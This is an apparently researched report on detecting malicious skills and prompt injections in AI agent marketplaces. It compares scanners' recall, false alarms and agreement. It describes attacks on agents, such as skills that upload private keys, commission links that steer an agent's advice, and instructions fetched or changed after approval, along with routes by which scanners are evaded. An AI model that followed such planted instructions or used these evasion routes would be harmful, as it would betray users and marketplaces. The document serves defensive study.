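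Surprise is defined as in the perplexity formula, so a low value means the model was likely to produce the key. The defender wants low surprise after clean text and high surprise after contaminated text. The weight β balances false alarms against missed attacks, and Liu, Jia and colleagues set it to 1. Their three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor, and renting one for that long would cost around $0.90.

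Tests of the trained detector covered seven language tasks, including summarisation and spam detection, and used 35,700 contaminated texts from nine kinds of attack. For each task, the detector flagged at most 1 of 100 clean texts. It missed at most 7% of the attacks in any combination of tasks. The original model, Mistral-7B, flagged between 89% and 100% of the clean texts when asked whether each one contained injected instructions. Mistral-7B is small and dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current judges, but it does show how much the training improved on simply asking the model.

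The detector also worked against most adaptive attackers who knew everything except the key. The exception was when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment classification. The detector missed 87% of these attacks. When the tasks match, the attacker can get a wrong answer by altering the data, without adding a new instruction, so nothing in the text has to divert the detection model from its key.

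*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) later found a structural weakness in known-answer detection as a whole and reported detection rates as low as 1.5% against an adaptive attack.

### Why known-answer detection does not suit whole prompts

The decision rule is reasonable for text that should contain no instructions, such as an email, a meeting transcript or a table in a custom assistant's knowledge files, but a shared prompt is meant to give a model a task. If the harmless version of the meeting-notes prompt comes after the request to repeat the key, the detection model may start to summarise instead. The key would then be missing, and the prompt would be classified as contaminated. The malicious version would be flagged for the same reason, so the test could not distinguish the two. DataSentinel's training should make this worse,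 since it makes the detection model more likely to follow instructions in the text it checks.

This is an inference from the rule, as nobody seems to have tested DataSentinel on whole shared prompts. Liu, Jia and colleagues warn that it may flag harmless instructions that a user includes in a chat. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on DataSentinel, tested it on messages from users to assistants with a system prompt, in eight subject areas. DataSentinel flagged between 18% and 66% of the harmless messages and missed between 31% and 73% of those that tried to override the system prompt.

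Their own detector compares a text with a higher-priority instruction, such as the system prompt. It uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, to decide whether the text contradicts that instruction, supports it or does neither. On the same messages, it wrongly flagged or missed at most about 1% in each subject area, but GPT-4o wrote both those messages and the training data.

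This is closer to what a marketplace needs because it allows for honest instructions. But when a platform screens a new listing, no user has given the agent a task yet, so the platform has no higher-priority instruction to compare with. It could use the listing's description, but then the author would control both sides of the comparison. Known-answer detection may still help with parts of a listing that should contain only data, such as sample transcripts.

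### Choosing which passages the judge reads

In June 2026, Etteib and colleagues proposed *Locate-and-Judge*, a scanner that uses a small model to find the passages that matter most to an agent and sends only those to a judge. They assume that an injected instruction can take effect only if it draws the attention of the model reading it. The harmful passage should therefore rank high even among many legitimate instructions, though not necessarily first.

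A parser first divides the skill into passages along its headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A small model, with half a billion parameters, then reads the whole skill with a prompt that asks it to understand the instructions. The prompt explicitly tells it not to judge whether the skill is malicious. The scanner measures how much attention each token receives from the end of the prompt, averaged over the model's last four layers, and adds up the results within each passage:

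passage score = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

Aᵢ is the average attention to the i-th of the passage's n tokens. The scanner keeps only the passages with the highest scores. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each of these with a little of the surrounding text and estimates how likely it is to contain a malicious instruction. If the highest estimate exceeds the threshold, the scanner flags the skill.

The small model gives no verdict, so instructions in a listing cannot simply dictate its answer. The passages the judge reads before giving its verdict can still hijack or persuade it, but it sees less of the rest of the listing, where an author would probably put reassuring claims.

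To calibrate the scanner, Etteib and colleagues built a collection of 762 skills, 139 of them malicious, by planting instructions in harmless skills. They used 151 skills to choose the number of passages and the threshold, and kept 141 for the final test, including the 21 malicious skills mentioned earlier. For the marketplace scan, they used a threshold that produced no false alarms on the calibration skills.

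In the final test, the five highest-ranked passages included the planted one in 86% of the malicious skills, and the top ten included it in 95%. Counting suspicious keywords also achieved 86% with five passages, so ranking by attention did better only when more passages were selected. The judge flagged 11 of the 21 malicious skills when it read five passages from each and 10 when it read every passage, so selecting passages gave it less to read without reducing recall. Most of the 10 misses with five passages were the judge's errors, since in at least 7 of them it had received the planted passage and cleared it.

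### A scan of 134,934 skills

Etteib and colleagues then ran the scanner on 102,194 skills from LobeHub, 30,228 from ClawHub and 2,512 from skills.sh. They kept five passages per skill and the threshold from the laboratory, but used an attention score that took less computation than the one in the final test, so the hit rates above are only a rough guide to the scan's hit rate.

The judge read an average of 660 tokens per skill, at an estimated total cost of $34. Reading every skill in full with the same judge took 1,878 tokens per skill and cost about $76. The paper's abstract calls the saving an order of magnitude, but these figures imply a factor of two to three. The choice of judge affected cost more, since even the full reading cost about $0.56 per 1,000 skills, far less than Huang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.5.

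The two reviewers described in the first section confirmed 131 of the flagged skills as malicious from the text alone, without running anything. Those 131 are about 0.1% of the skills scanned. The true share of malicious skills may well be higher, because nobody reviewed the unflagged ones.

Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131, and the full reading found 81, including 22 that Locate-and-Judge missed. The false alarms that Etteib and colleagues report imply a precision of about 83% for Locate-and-Judge and 92% for the full reading, again leaving out disputed cases and offensive or dual-use tools. Only 3 of the 133 skills that both methods flagged were false alarms.

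The difference was largest for the 82 hidden malicious skills, which looked like ordinary tools. One claimed to back up credentials securely but uploaded the user's private keys. Another analysed stocks but used a single line of configuration to send every request through a server the attacker controlled. Locate-and-Judge found 68 of the 82, while the full reading found 37. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation diluted the signal when the judge read everything. Locate-and-Judge may also have done better because it gives the judge five chances to raise an alarm and counts only the highest score.

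Selecting passages also had disadvantages. Of the 22 skills that only the full reading found, 13 contained a short installation command that the parser had not separated from the surrounding text. Locate-and-Judge alone raised 20 of the 27 false alarms, mostly on harmless text about security. A judge that reads only a few lines may miss the explanation that makes them harmless. The skills.sh audit handled this correctly.

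The researchers also compared scanners on a smaller set of 65 malicious and 13 harmless skills from the review. Locate-and-Judge found 62 of the malicious skills and had an F1 of 0.925, while SkillSpector found 13 and Cisco's scanner found 10. This comparison favours Locate-and-Judge, because the skills came from its own flags and those of the full reading. Its F1 is also only slightly higher than the 0.91 a scanner would have scored by flagging all 78 skills.

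Some of the clearest evidence of malice came from comparing listings. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills that seemed to have unrelated authors but led to the same attacker-controlled servers. Locate-and-Judge alone flagged skills in four of the groups, but it flagged each one separately, and only the comparison revealed the connection.

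## How accurate are scanners on real listings?

Measuring a scanner's accuracy on a marketplace requires knowing which listings are malicious, and usually nobody knows. Most marketplace labels come from scanners, so comparing a scanner with those labels only shows whether two automated systems agree. Human review solves part of the problem. Reviewers for Etteib and colleagues read 359 flagged skills, which let them estimate precision but not recall, because they read none of the unflagged skills.

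Published figures are easy to confuse. A flag rate is the share of all listings that a scanner flags. Agreement is how often two scanners give the same listing the same result. Accuracy is how well a scanner's results match labels from an independent source, and recall and the false-positive rate both measure it. Flag rates and agreement don't establish accuracy, because a scanner can flag the right number of listings but choose the wrong ones, and two scanners can agree because they make the same mistakes.

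### Disagreement on ClawHub

Koc and colleagues published what seems to be the largest comparison of scanners on the same listings, covering the 67,453 skills public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware, flagged 7.75% of them as suspicious or malicious. Static pattern rules flagged 6.57%, and SkillSpector, which assesses instructions and requested access, flagged 48.71%. Missing or failed scans counted as no flag.

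| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static rules only | 805 | 1.19% |
| SkillSpector and static rules | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| SkillSpector and VirusTotal | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal and static rules | 118 | 0.17% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. Koc and colleagues treat this lack of overlap as their main result, but much of it comes from SkillSpector, which produced 91% of the single-scanner flags. SkillSpector flags half the marketplace, so it will often be the only scanner to flag a skill. The overlap looks larger as a share of the other scanners' flags, since SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal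 flagged.

The simplest measure of agreement is misleading here. VirusTotal and the static rules gave the same result for 87.42% of skills, but mainly because both flag so few. Koc and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The term pₒ is the share of skills for which two scanners gave the same result. The term pₑ is the share expected if each scanner flagged skills at random at its own flag rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By chance, VirusTotal and the static rules would both flag about 0.5% of skills (7.75% × 6.57%) and both pass about 86.2% (92.25% × 93.43%), so pₑ is 86.70%. Their kappa is (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670), or 0.054. Kappa is 0.045 for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 0.082 for the static rules and SkillSpector. All three values count as "slight"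 agreement on a widely used scale.

Kappa can't get very high when two scanners have such different flag rates. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, it would still have flagged over 27,000 others, and the counts in the table imply that kappa would be only 0.16. The maximum kappa for SkillSpector and the static rules is 0.14, so their actual kappa of 0.082 is more than half the maximum. VirusTotal and the static rules have similar flag rates and a maximum kappa of 0.91, so their actual kappa of 0.054 reflects real disagreement. These two scanners flagged 586 skills in common, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

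Low agreement doesn't show which scanner is wrong, or whether any of them is. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different risks, not because they are defective. This is plausible given what each scanner reads, but it can't be tested on their data without independent labels. Two of the six authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so this explanation also suits their employers. They did publish the data and acknowledge that the labels are a "silver standard", meaning automated verdicts that no person has checked. They also say that people independently confirmed some of the skills were malicious, but they left those labels out of the first release.

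### The 206 malicious verdicts

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan called malicious (72.8%), while SkillSpector flagged only 14 (6.8%). These figures shouldn't be read as recall, because ClawScan's model had the scanners' results as input when it classified the skills. VirusTotal's malware reports may well have led to many of the malicious verdicts, in which case the 72.8% partly measures ClawScan's reliance on VirusTotal.

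Koc and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the evidence is. Most of the malicious verdicts seem to rest on malware in bundled files, which VirusTotal checks, while the instructions that SkillSpector reads can look ordinary.

This doesn't fully explain why SkillSpector flagged a much smaller share of malicious skills than of clean ones (32.7%). Missing results could be part of the reason, because SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills in the dataset, and any of the 206 malicious skills among them would count as unflagged.

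The same circularity affects the 25,504 suspicious verdicts. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of these skills and was the only scanner to flag 56.3% of them. This could mean SkillSpector is good at finding skills that need review, or that ClawScan tends to repeat SkillSpector's findings. Both use language models, so they could also share biases, as Koc and colleagues acknowledge.

ClawScan sometimes disagrees with its inputs, though. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan called 1,847 clean and only 150 malicious. Either it corrected many false alarms or it cleared some real malware, and only human review could establish which.

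### Flag rates in March 2026

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared scanners across marketplaces in *Context Matters*. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and the marketplaces ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. They gathered the marketplaces' own scan results and ran two more scanners themselves, Cisco's and a classifier built on GPT-5.3.

| Scanner | Flag rate on ClawHub | Flag rate on skills.sh |
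|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Gen | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 classifier | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Most of the apparent gap in risk between the two marketplaces may come from the choice of scanner. Their own results make ClawHub look several times as dangerous as skills.sh, but Cisco's scanner, which ran on both, found a much smaller difference.

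VirusTotal's flag rate on ClawHub fell from 36.2% in March to 7.75% at the end of May. The number of flagged skills rose only from 4,421 to 5,225, while the number with a usable result grew more than fivefold. The newer skills may have been much safer, or VirusTotal or ClawHub may have changed what counted as suspicious. In either case, a flag rate reflects one scanner's settings on one date and is a poor estimate of how many listings are malicious.

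All five scanners used on skills.sh had results for 27,111 of its skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, or 31%. Of the flagged skills, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and just 33 had flags from all five. The GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, not much more than the 27% it flagged across skills.sh as a whole.

Counting by project makes the problem look far worse. Holzbauer and colleagues count a repository (the folder in which a developer keeps a project) as malicious if any scanner flags any skill in it. By that rule, 46% of the repositories on skills.sh counted as malicious, as did 61% of those with more than 1,000 installations. Repositories with many skills give the scanners more chances to raise a false alarm.

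### Flagged skills in their repositories

A skill that runs commands on a remote server may look alarming on its own but ordinary inside a well-documented project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how often such context would explain a flag. They randomly sampled 3,000 skill-repository pairs from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had rated as high risk, and could download the repository for 2,887 of those pairs.

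A language model then compared each skill with excerpts from the repository's documentation and up to three of its code files. It assessed whether the skill and repository covered the same subject, whether their code was similar, and whether the repository seemed malicious. The researchers calculated a score based 70% on this comparison and 30% on the repository's age, size, activity and popularity. In about 72% of cases, the skill's subject matched the repository's at least moderately.

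Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. This is the share of flagged skills in one sample, not the share of all skills that are malicious. The sample excluded ClawHub, which hosts skills itself and provides no GitHub repository for comparison.

The result suggests that most of the original flags were false alarms, but the test for "suspicious" was narrow. In the 15 remaining cases, the skill fitted its repository and the repository looked suspicious. A platform would also want to catch a harmful skill slipped into a respectable project, but this test might miss it. Holzbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that a capable attacker could build a repository that makes a malicious skill look legitimate.

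Two researchers checked the result by hand on 20 randomly chosen repositories. Two of the repositories were no longer available, and the researchers independently judged the other 18 benign. With so few cases, the true share of malicious repositories among the flagged ones could still be as high as about 15%. Nobody checked unflagged skills, so the study doesn't measure recall.

Holzbauer and colleagues also found a risk that no scan at upload can detect. Both skills.sh and SkillsDirectory fetched skills from GitHub at installation, and 121 of those skills pointed to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent a takeover and informed the marketplaces.

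### A benchmark with stricter labels

Measuring recall requires malicious skills whose labels do not come from scanners. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., August 2026) combines 13 public collections into one benchmark. A skill counts as malicious only if its text is available and its source has better evidence than a scan, such as human review combined with a test run, or a record that researchers deliberately planted the attack. The benchmark excludes all of ClawHub's automated labels and records even skills that ClawScan called malicious as "uncertain".

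Removing duplicates left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. Another 34 texts that appeared with both labels were also removed. One of these, a spreadsheet skill, appeared in four records, two labeled harmless and two labeled malicious. The labels probably described the situation in which an agent had used the skill, so a scanner that reads only the text could not have got all four right.

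Only part of the benchmark comes from real listings. Of the 8,414 malicious records before deduplication, Wang and colleagues could trace just 413 to real marketplaces or repositories. Another 3,944 came from a collection that mixes real and generated attacks without reliably labeling which are which. Researchers constructed nearly all the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested three scanners, including *SkillFortify*, and trained a word-frequency classifier for comparison. To see how well the classifier worked on unfamiliar material, they trained it without three of the collections and then tested it on those three.

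| Scanner | Recall, whole benchmark | False-positive rate, whole benchmark | Recall, three collections | False-positive rate, three collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (no language model) | 6.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector (no language model) | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| SkillFortify | 56.6% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | not tested | not tested | 95.6% | 62.4% |

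None of these results would be good enough for a marketplace. Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector seldom flagged harmless skills but missed nearly all the malicious ones. On the three collections, SkillFortify flagged harmless skills twice as often as malicious ones. One of those collections came from SkillFortify's own benchmark, and without it SkillFortify's results would have been worse.

The classifier's false-positive rate was only 9.4% when its training data included skills from every collection. It flagged a harmless skill for a Wix developer tool only when trained without the three collections, although the skill's text was the same. A marketplace that buys a classifier trained on someone else's data could get similar false positives.

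The low recall of Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector does not show how well they work on ClawHub, because every scanner received only a skill's main instruction file, without the bundled code, and SkillSpector ran without its language model. The test is closer to screening plain prompts, which are also just text, but some of the malicious skills may have carried their attack in the missing files.

### Complete skills and language models

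*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, from November 2026, tested six scanners in a way closer to how marketplaces use them. It gave the scanners complete skills where available and ran several of them with different language models. The test set had 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets.

The new reviewers first checked the labels of the real skills. They accepted only 95 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and judged 34 benign and the other 28 merely risky or of unclear intent. On this stricter reading, the share of malicious skills in that study would fall from 0.16% to about 0.1%. Removing duplicates left 193 of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* had found in ClawHub repositories, and the reviewers confirmed 148 of those.

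The table shows some of the results. The last two columns cover only the 95 and 148 confirmed real skills. A.I.G is the Tencent scanner that ClawHub added after June, and *skill-vetter* is a set of written instructions that a coding agent follows to review a skill.

| Scanner | Language model | Recall, all datasets | False-positive rate, all datasets | Recall, 95 real skills | Recall, 148 real skills |
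|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | none | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 41.2% |
| Cisco | none | 36.1% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 23.0% |
| Cisco | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | 38.9% | 98.6% |
| SkillSpector | none | 52.0% | 17.3% | 95.8% | 41.2% |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 98.9% | 87.8% |
| A.I.G | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 79.1% |
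| A.I.G | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 47.4% | 93.2% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 87.4% | 94.6% |

Adding a language model greatly improved recall overall. The best guide to plain prompts is a dataset whose attacks are written in ordinary language instead of code, and the improvement was largest there. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of those attacks and SkillSpector caught 11.8%. Adding Qwen3.6 raised those rates to 96.8% and 64.5%. However, researchers wrote these attacks for testing, and real ones may be harder to recognise.

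Results on real skills varied much more. A.I.G with DeepSeek-V4 caught four fifths of all the malicious skills but fewer than a tenth of the 95. SkillSpector without a language model did surprisingly well on the 95. That may be partly because Liu and colleagues used pattern rules to find them, and SkillSpector's methods build on related work by some of the same researchers. Skills that every known method misses never enter such a dataset, so recall on the whole marketplace could be lower.

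Even the best overall result seems fragile. In the main test, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had a recall of 93%. On a further benchmark of 154 malicious skills, its recall was about 29%, and it missed an average of 109 skills per run over three runs.

The accuracy of a single product also varies widely between studies. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.8% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 36.1% and 12% here, and 91% and 55% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), whose test included only 60 harmless skills. The studies differed in the files they gave the scanner, the skills they chose and possibly how severe a finding had to be to count as a flag, so an accuracy figure for the scanner means little without those details.

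### Unstable verdicts and common errors

A scanner that uses a language model can also give different verdicts on the same skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* ran four scanners three times each with Qwen3.6 and identical settings. On the real skills from Liu and colleagues' dataset, SkillSpector's verdict changed at least once for 57% of skills, A.I.G's for 64% and Cisco's for 16%. The overall scores stayed fairly stable because the changes largely cancelled out, but a publisher might have a skill blocked one day and approved the next.

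The most common cause of false alarms, accounting for 36% of the findings the researchers analysed, was access to passwords, keys or local settings. About half of these findings concerned normal use of a service, such as a phone-call skill that was blocked for sending its access key back to the company that had issued it. Another 10% of the findings concerned text that sounded like an injected command. In 45% of those, the text was an instruction that served the skill's purpose, such as continuing to the next stage without asking, and in 40% a keyword or pattern had matched unrelated text. Plain prompts consist of instructions, so they could easily set off the same false alarms.

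In 64% to 90% of the attacks that scanners with a language model missed, depending on the scanner, the harmful part appeared in a finding that the scanner then rated too low or dismissed. The most common reason given in skill-vetter's reports was that the skill contained no code to carry out the malicious instructions. A platform that applied this reasoning to plain prompts would clear almost all of them.

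### When few listings are malicious

Suppose a platform has 100,000 listings, of which 300 are malicious. (The example is hypothetical, but 0.3% is also the share of malicious verdicts in ClawHub's May snapshot.) A scanner with a recall of 90% flags 270 of the malicious listings. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,985 of the 99,700 harmless ones:

precision = 270 / (270 + 4,985) ≈ 5%

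A moderator would have to read about 19 flagged listings to find one that is malicious. The table shows how much depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Malicious listings flagged | Harmless listings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 | 4,985 | 5% |
| 1% | 270 | 997 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 270 | about 100 | 73% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. A scanner that caught all 300 malicious listings but kept the 5% false-positive rate would still have a precision below 6%, because it would produce only 30 more correct flags alongside the same nearly 5,000 false ones.

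The best scanner in the November study, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, would not do well on this platform either. Its precision was 95.7% in the test, where 60% of the skills were malicious. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 279 of the 300 malicious listings here and about 6,280 harmless ones, for a precision of 4%. A scanner that rarely raises false alarms can still miss most malicious listings. SkillSpector without its language model flagged only 4 of the 2,235 harmless skills in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 180 listings here, but it would find only about 10 of the malicious ones.

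Existing benchmarks are also too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Confirming it with the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,000 harmless listings with no false alarms. ClawHub's static rules flagged none of the 591 harmless skills in the November study, but their true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.5%, or about 500 false flags on the hypothetical platform.

A live marketplace provides another check, because nearly every flag is a false positive when malicious listings are rare. In a later crawl of ClawHub, the November researchers found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of about 84,600 skills. Even if 12% of them were malicious, as in Koi's first audit, and SkillSpector caught every one, it would still have flagged 38% of the harmless skills. Its highest false-positive rate in the researchers' own test was 22%.

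One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers left risky and suspicious skills out of the test, because the scanners have no separate category for them. A marketplace can't leave such skills out, and ClawScan classified more than a third of ClawHub's skills as suspicious in May. Some of SkillSpector's advice may also be reasonable, since its warnings don't imply malice.

A marketplace could measure its scanner's false-positive rate fairly easily by having people review a random sample of listings. With 1,000 harmless listings, it could estimate a rate of 5% to within about 1.5 percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure. If 0.3% of listings are malicious, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 30, and reviewers may not agree on which ones they are.

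## Does combining scanners close the gaps?

ClawHub and skills.sh both run several scanners on each skill. This makes sense if the scanners make different mistakes, because one can catch what another misses. How much a second scanner adds depends on how often both miss the same malicious listing, which you can't work out from each scanner's accuracy alone.

### The arithmetic of a second scanner

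Suppose two scanners each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the platform flags a listing when either scanner does. If their errors are independent, the second scanner misses 20% of the attacks that the first one missed:

combined recall = 1 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 96%

A harmless listing now has to pass both scanners:

combined false-positive rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

If both scanners miss the same attacks, recall stays at 80%. Real scanners probably fall in between. For example, if the second scanner misses half of what the first one missed, combined recall is 1 − 0.20 × 0.50, or 90%.

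The table applies these rates to the hypothetical platform from the previous section, which has 300 malicious listings among 100,000. It assumes that false alarms are independent in every case.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious listings flagged | Harmless listings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 80% | 5% | 240 | 4,985 | 4.6% |
| Either scanner, independent misses | 96% | 9.75% | 288 | 9,721 | 2.9% |
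| Either scanner, identical misses | 80% | 9.75% | 240 | 9,721 | 2.4% |
| Both scanners, independent misses | 64% | 0.25% | 192 | 249 | 44% |

If the scanners miss listings independently, the second one finds 48 more malicious listings but adds 4,736 false alarms, or about 99 for each extra detection. If they miss the same listings, the second scanner adds just as many false alarms and no detections. Requiring both scanners to flag a listing would save moderators a lot of reading but let through 108 of the 300 malicious listings.

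False alarms can overlap too, so the false-positive rate may rise less, but it can still become very high. On ClawHub in May 2026, a rule that flagged any skill that at least one scanner had flagged would have flagged 53% of the marketplace.

The low agreement between ClawHub's scanners is weak evidence that they rarely miss the same attacks, because agreement is measured over all skills and malicious ones are a tiny minority. Two scanners can disagree about thousands of harmless skills and still miss the same malicious ones.

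ClawScan can dismiss the other scanners' false alarms, so ClawHub doesn't use an either-or rule. But when the other scanners all miss an attack, only ClawScan is left to catch it, and it may miss the attack for the same reason.

### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026. VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main defences at the time. The team found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, and divided them into three categories:

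| Category | Skills | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Data-stealing malware | 2 | Installed programs that steal data from Macs |
| Evasion | 1 | Delivered similar malware in a package too large for many scanners to process |
| Agentic threats | 2 | Used the agent's advice or actions to make money for the publisher |

The two data-stealing skills posed as assistants for financial traders. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the campaign Koi had exposed in February, but with new servers. ClawHub's audit had passed one skill and had no verdict on the other.

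The security company JFrog had publicly identified the oversized skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still gave it a clean result and people could still download it.

One of the agentic threats was presented as a way to compare financial products, but it sent users to them through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and sell at a profit once outsiders started buying.

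The agentic threats show a different weakness in scanners from the one shown by the oversized skill. The financial adviser's instructions openly told the agent always to use the commission links, so a scanner could read the relevant text. But it had to classify a conflict of interest as harmful, even though commission links are common on honest websites. A second malware scanner would probably not help with that.

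Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that it was working with NVIDIA to scan and document every skill. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, might help with misleading instructions but not with known malware.

Five skills are too few to estimate ClawHub's recall, and Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such threats, including a product from Koi. Still, the findings show that malicious skills could get past ClawHub's combined checks, in one case for about two months after public disclosure.

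### Content that scanners do not read

A scanner can't detect an attack in content it never processes. The content may be too large, in a format the scanner doesn't support, or in a part of the package that it doesn't open. If two scanners have the same limit, they both miss whatever lies beyond it.

Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026) that it got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It says this is partly because a skill can contain any combination of code, data and ordinary language. A scanner that handles most formats well may therefore still leave a gap.

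The cost of running models also encourages platforms to use weaker ones and shorter inputs. According to Trail of Bits, a large skill can fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and make its assessment of the most important parts less precise. Limiting how much the model reads avoids this but leaves some content unexamined.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) measured one such gap, for skills whose harmful instructions are in images. It ran five scanners, including Cisco's and SkillFortify, in their default configurations on 28 clean skills and 36 compromised versions. The best scanner flagged 4 of the 36 compromised skills (11.1%), and two scanners flagged fewer than 6%.

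Even those figures overstate what the scanners detected. The researchers found that the scanners raised largely the same alerts on the compromised skills as on the clean versions, because most alerts concerned material that was there before the compromise. Combining the five scanners would therefore have added little, since all of them mainly examine text and code.

Other configurations might do better, particularly if they use a model that can interpret images. The gap matters less for plain prompts, which are usually short and contain only text. It could matter for custom assistants, because their creators can upload knowledge files that the scanner may not read.

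### Instructions fetched later

A listing can include an instruction for an agent to fetch outside content, such as a setup guide or a list of products. The scanner reads the instruction, but the agent later reads the content itself. If the harmful part is in that content, the text the scanner read may be harmless.

Blocking every listing with an outside connection would be impractical. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills and found that about 22% relied on external online services, 15% on software packages and 9% on other skills. These figures include a lot of ordinary software and don't measure how many skills fetch instructions.

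Dependencies can have dependencies of their own. A meeting-notes skill might rely on a calendar skill that connects to an outside service, and a scanner that reads only the meeting-notes skill would miss that service. In the study, 93% of the connections to potentially vulnerable services of one common type were indirect. Between 60% and 78% of the dependencies on security-relevant skills were also indirect.

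These percentages don't show how many skills are dangerous, because a security-relevant or potentially vulnerable dependency isn't necessarily malicious. But Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill in one developer's collection. They also found that 59% of skills share their name with another skill, which makes it harder for a scanner to identify the skill a listing refers to.

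### Changes after approval

A scanner's verdict applies only to the version it read. Authors update their listings, and a new owner may take over an account or a code repository. Running two scanners at upload doesn't help, because both verdicts become outdated at the same moment.

ClawHub's daily rescans, which The Hacker News reported in February 2026, should catch some altered files and some malware that nobody had identified at the first scan. If the scanners read only the skill's package, they can't detect a change to an outside page the skill links to, because the package's files stay the same. A scanner that also followed the link would check the page only as it was at that moment, and the page could change before the next scan.

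The financial adviser that Unit 42 found fetched its product list from the publisher's website each time someone used it, so the publisher could change its recommendations after people had installed the adviser.

The Hacker News (2026) describes a June test in which the security company AIR published a skill that relied on outside instructions. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, and AIR then changed those instructions. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents and collected only email addresses. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The underlying gap is better established, because the scanners involved examine only the submitted package.

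A plain prompt can have the same gap if the user's chatbot can open web pages. If it can't, the copied text is all the model receives from the author, and later changes to the listing don't affect existing copies.

### Harm from separate parts

Some harm arises only when a user combines separate listings. Suppose one skill saves meeting summaries in a folder, and another publishes everything in that folder to a website. Both do what their descriptions claim, but a user who installs both may publish confidential meeting summaries. Running a second scanner on each skill would not help, because neither skill is harmful on its own.

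Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common such combinations are on ClawHub. They used pattern rules to identify which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten risky combinations of capabilities. Of 1,520 skills, 651 had no risky combination by themselves, and those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs:

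651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575

The rules flagged 47,075 of these pairs because the two skills together had one or more risky combinations. Since this method was meant to catch as much as possible, the researchers checked a sample of 200 flagged combinations. Two language models assessed each one, and then a person reviewed it. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks. With a further assumption about how the combinations overlap, this implies that about 4% of all the pairs are risky.

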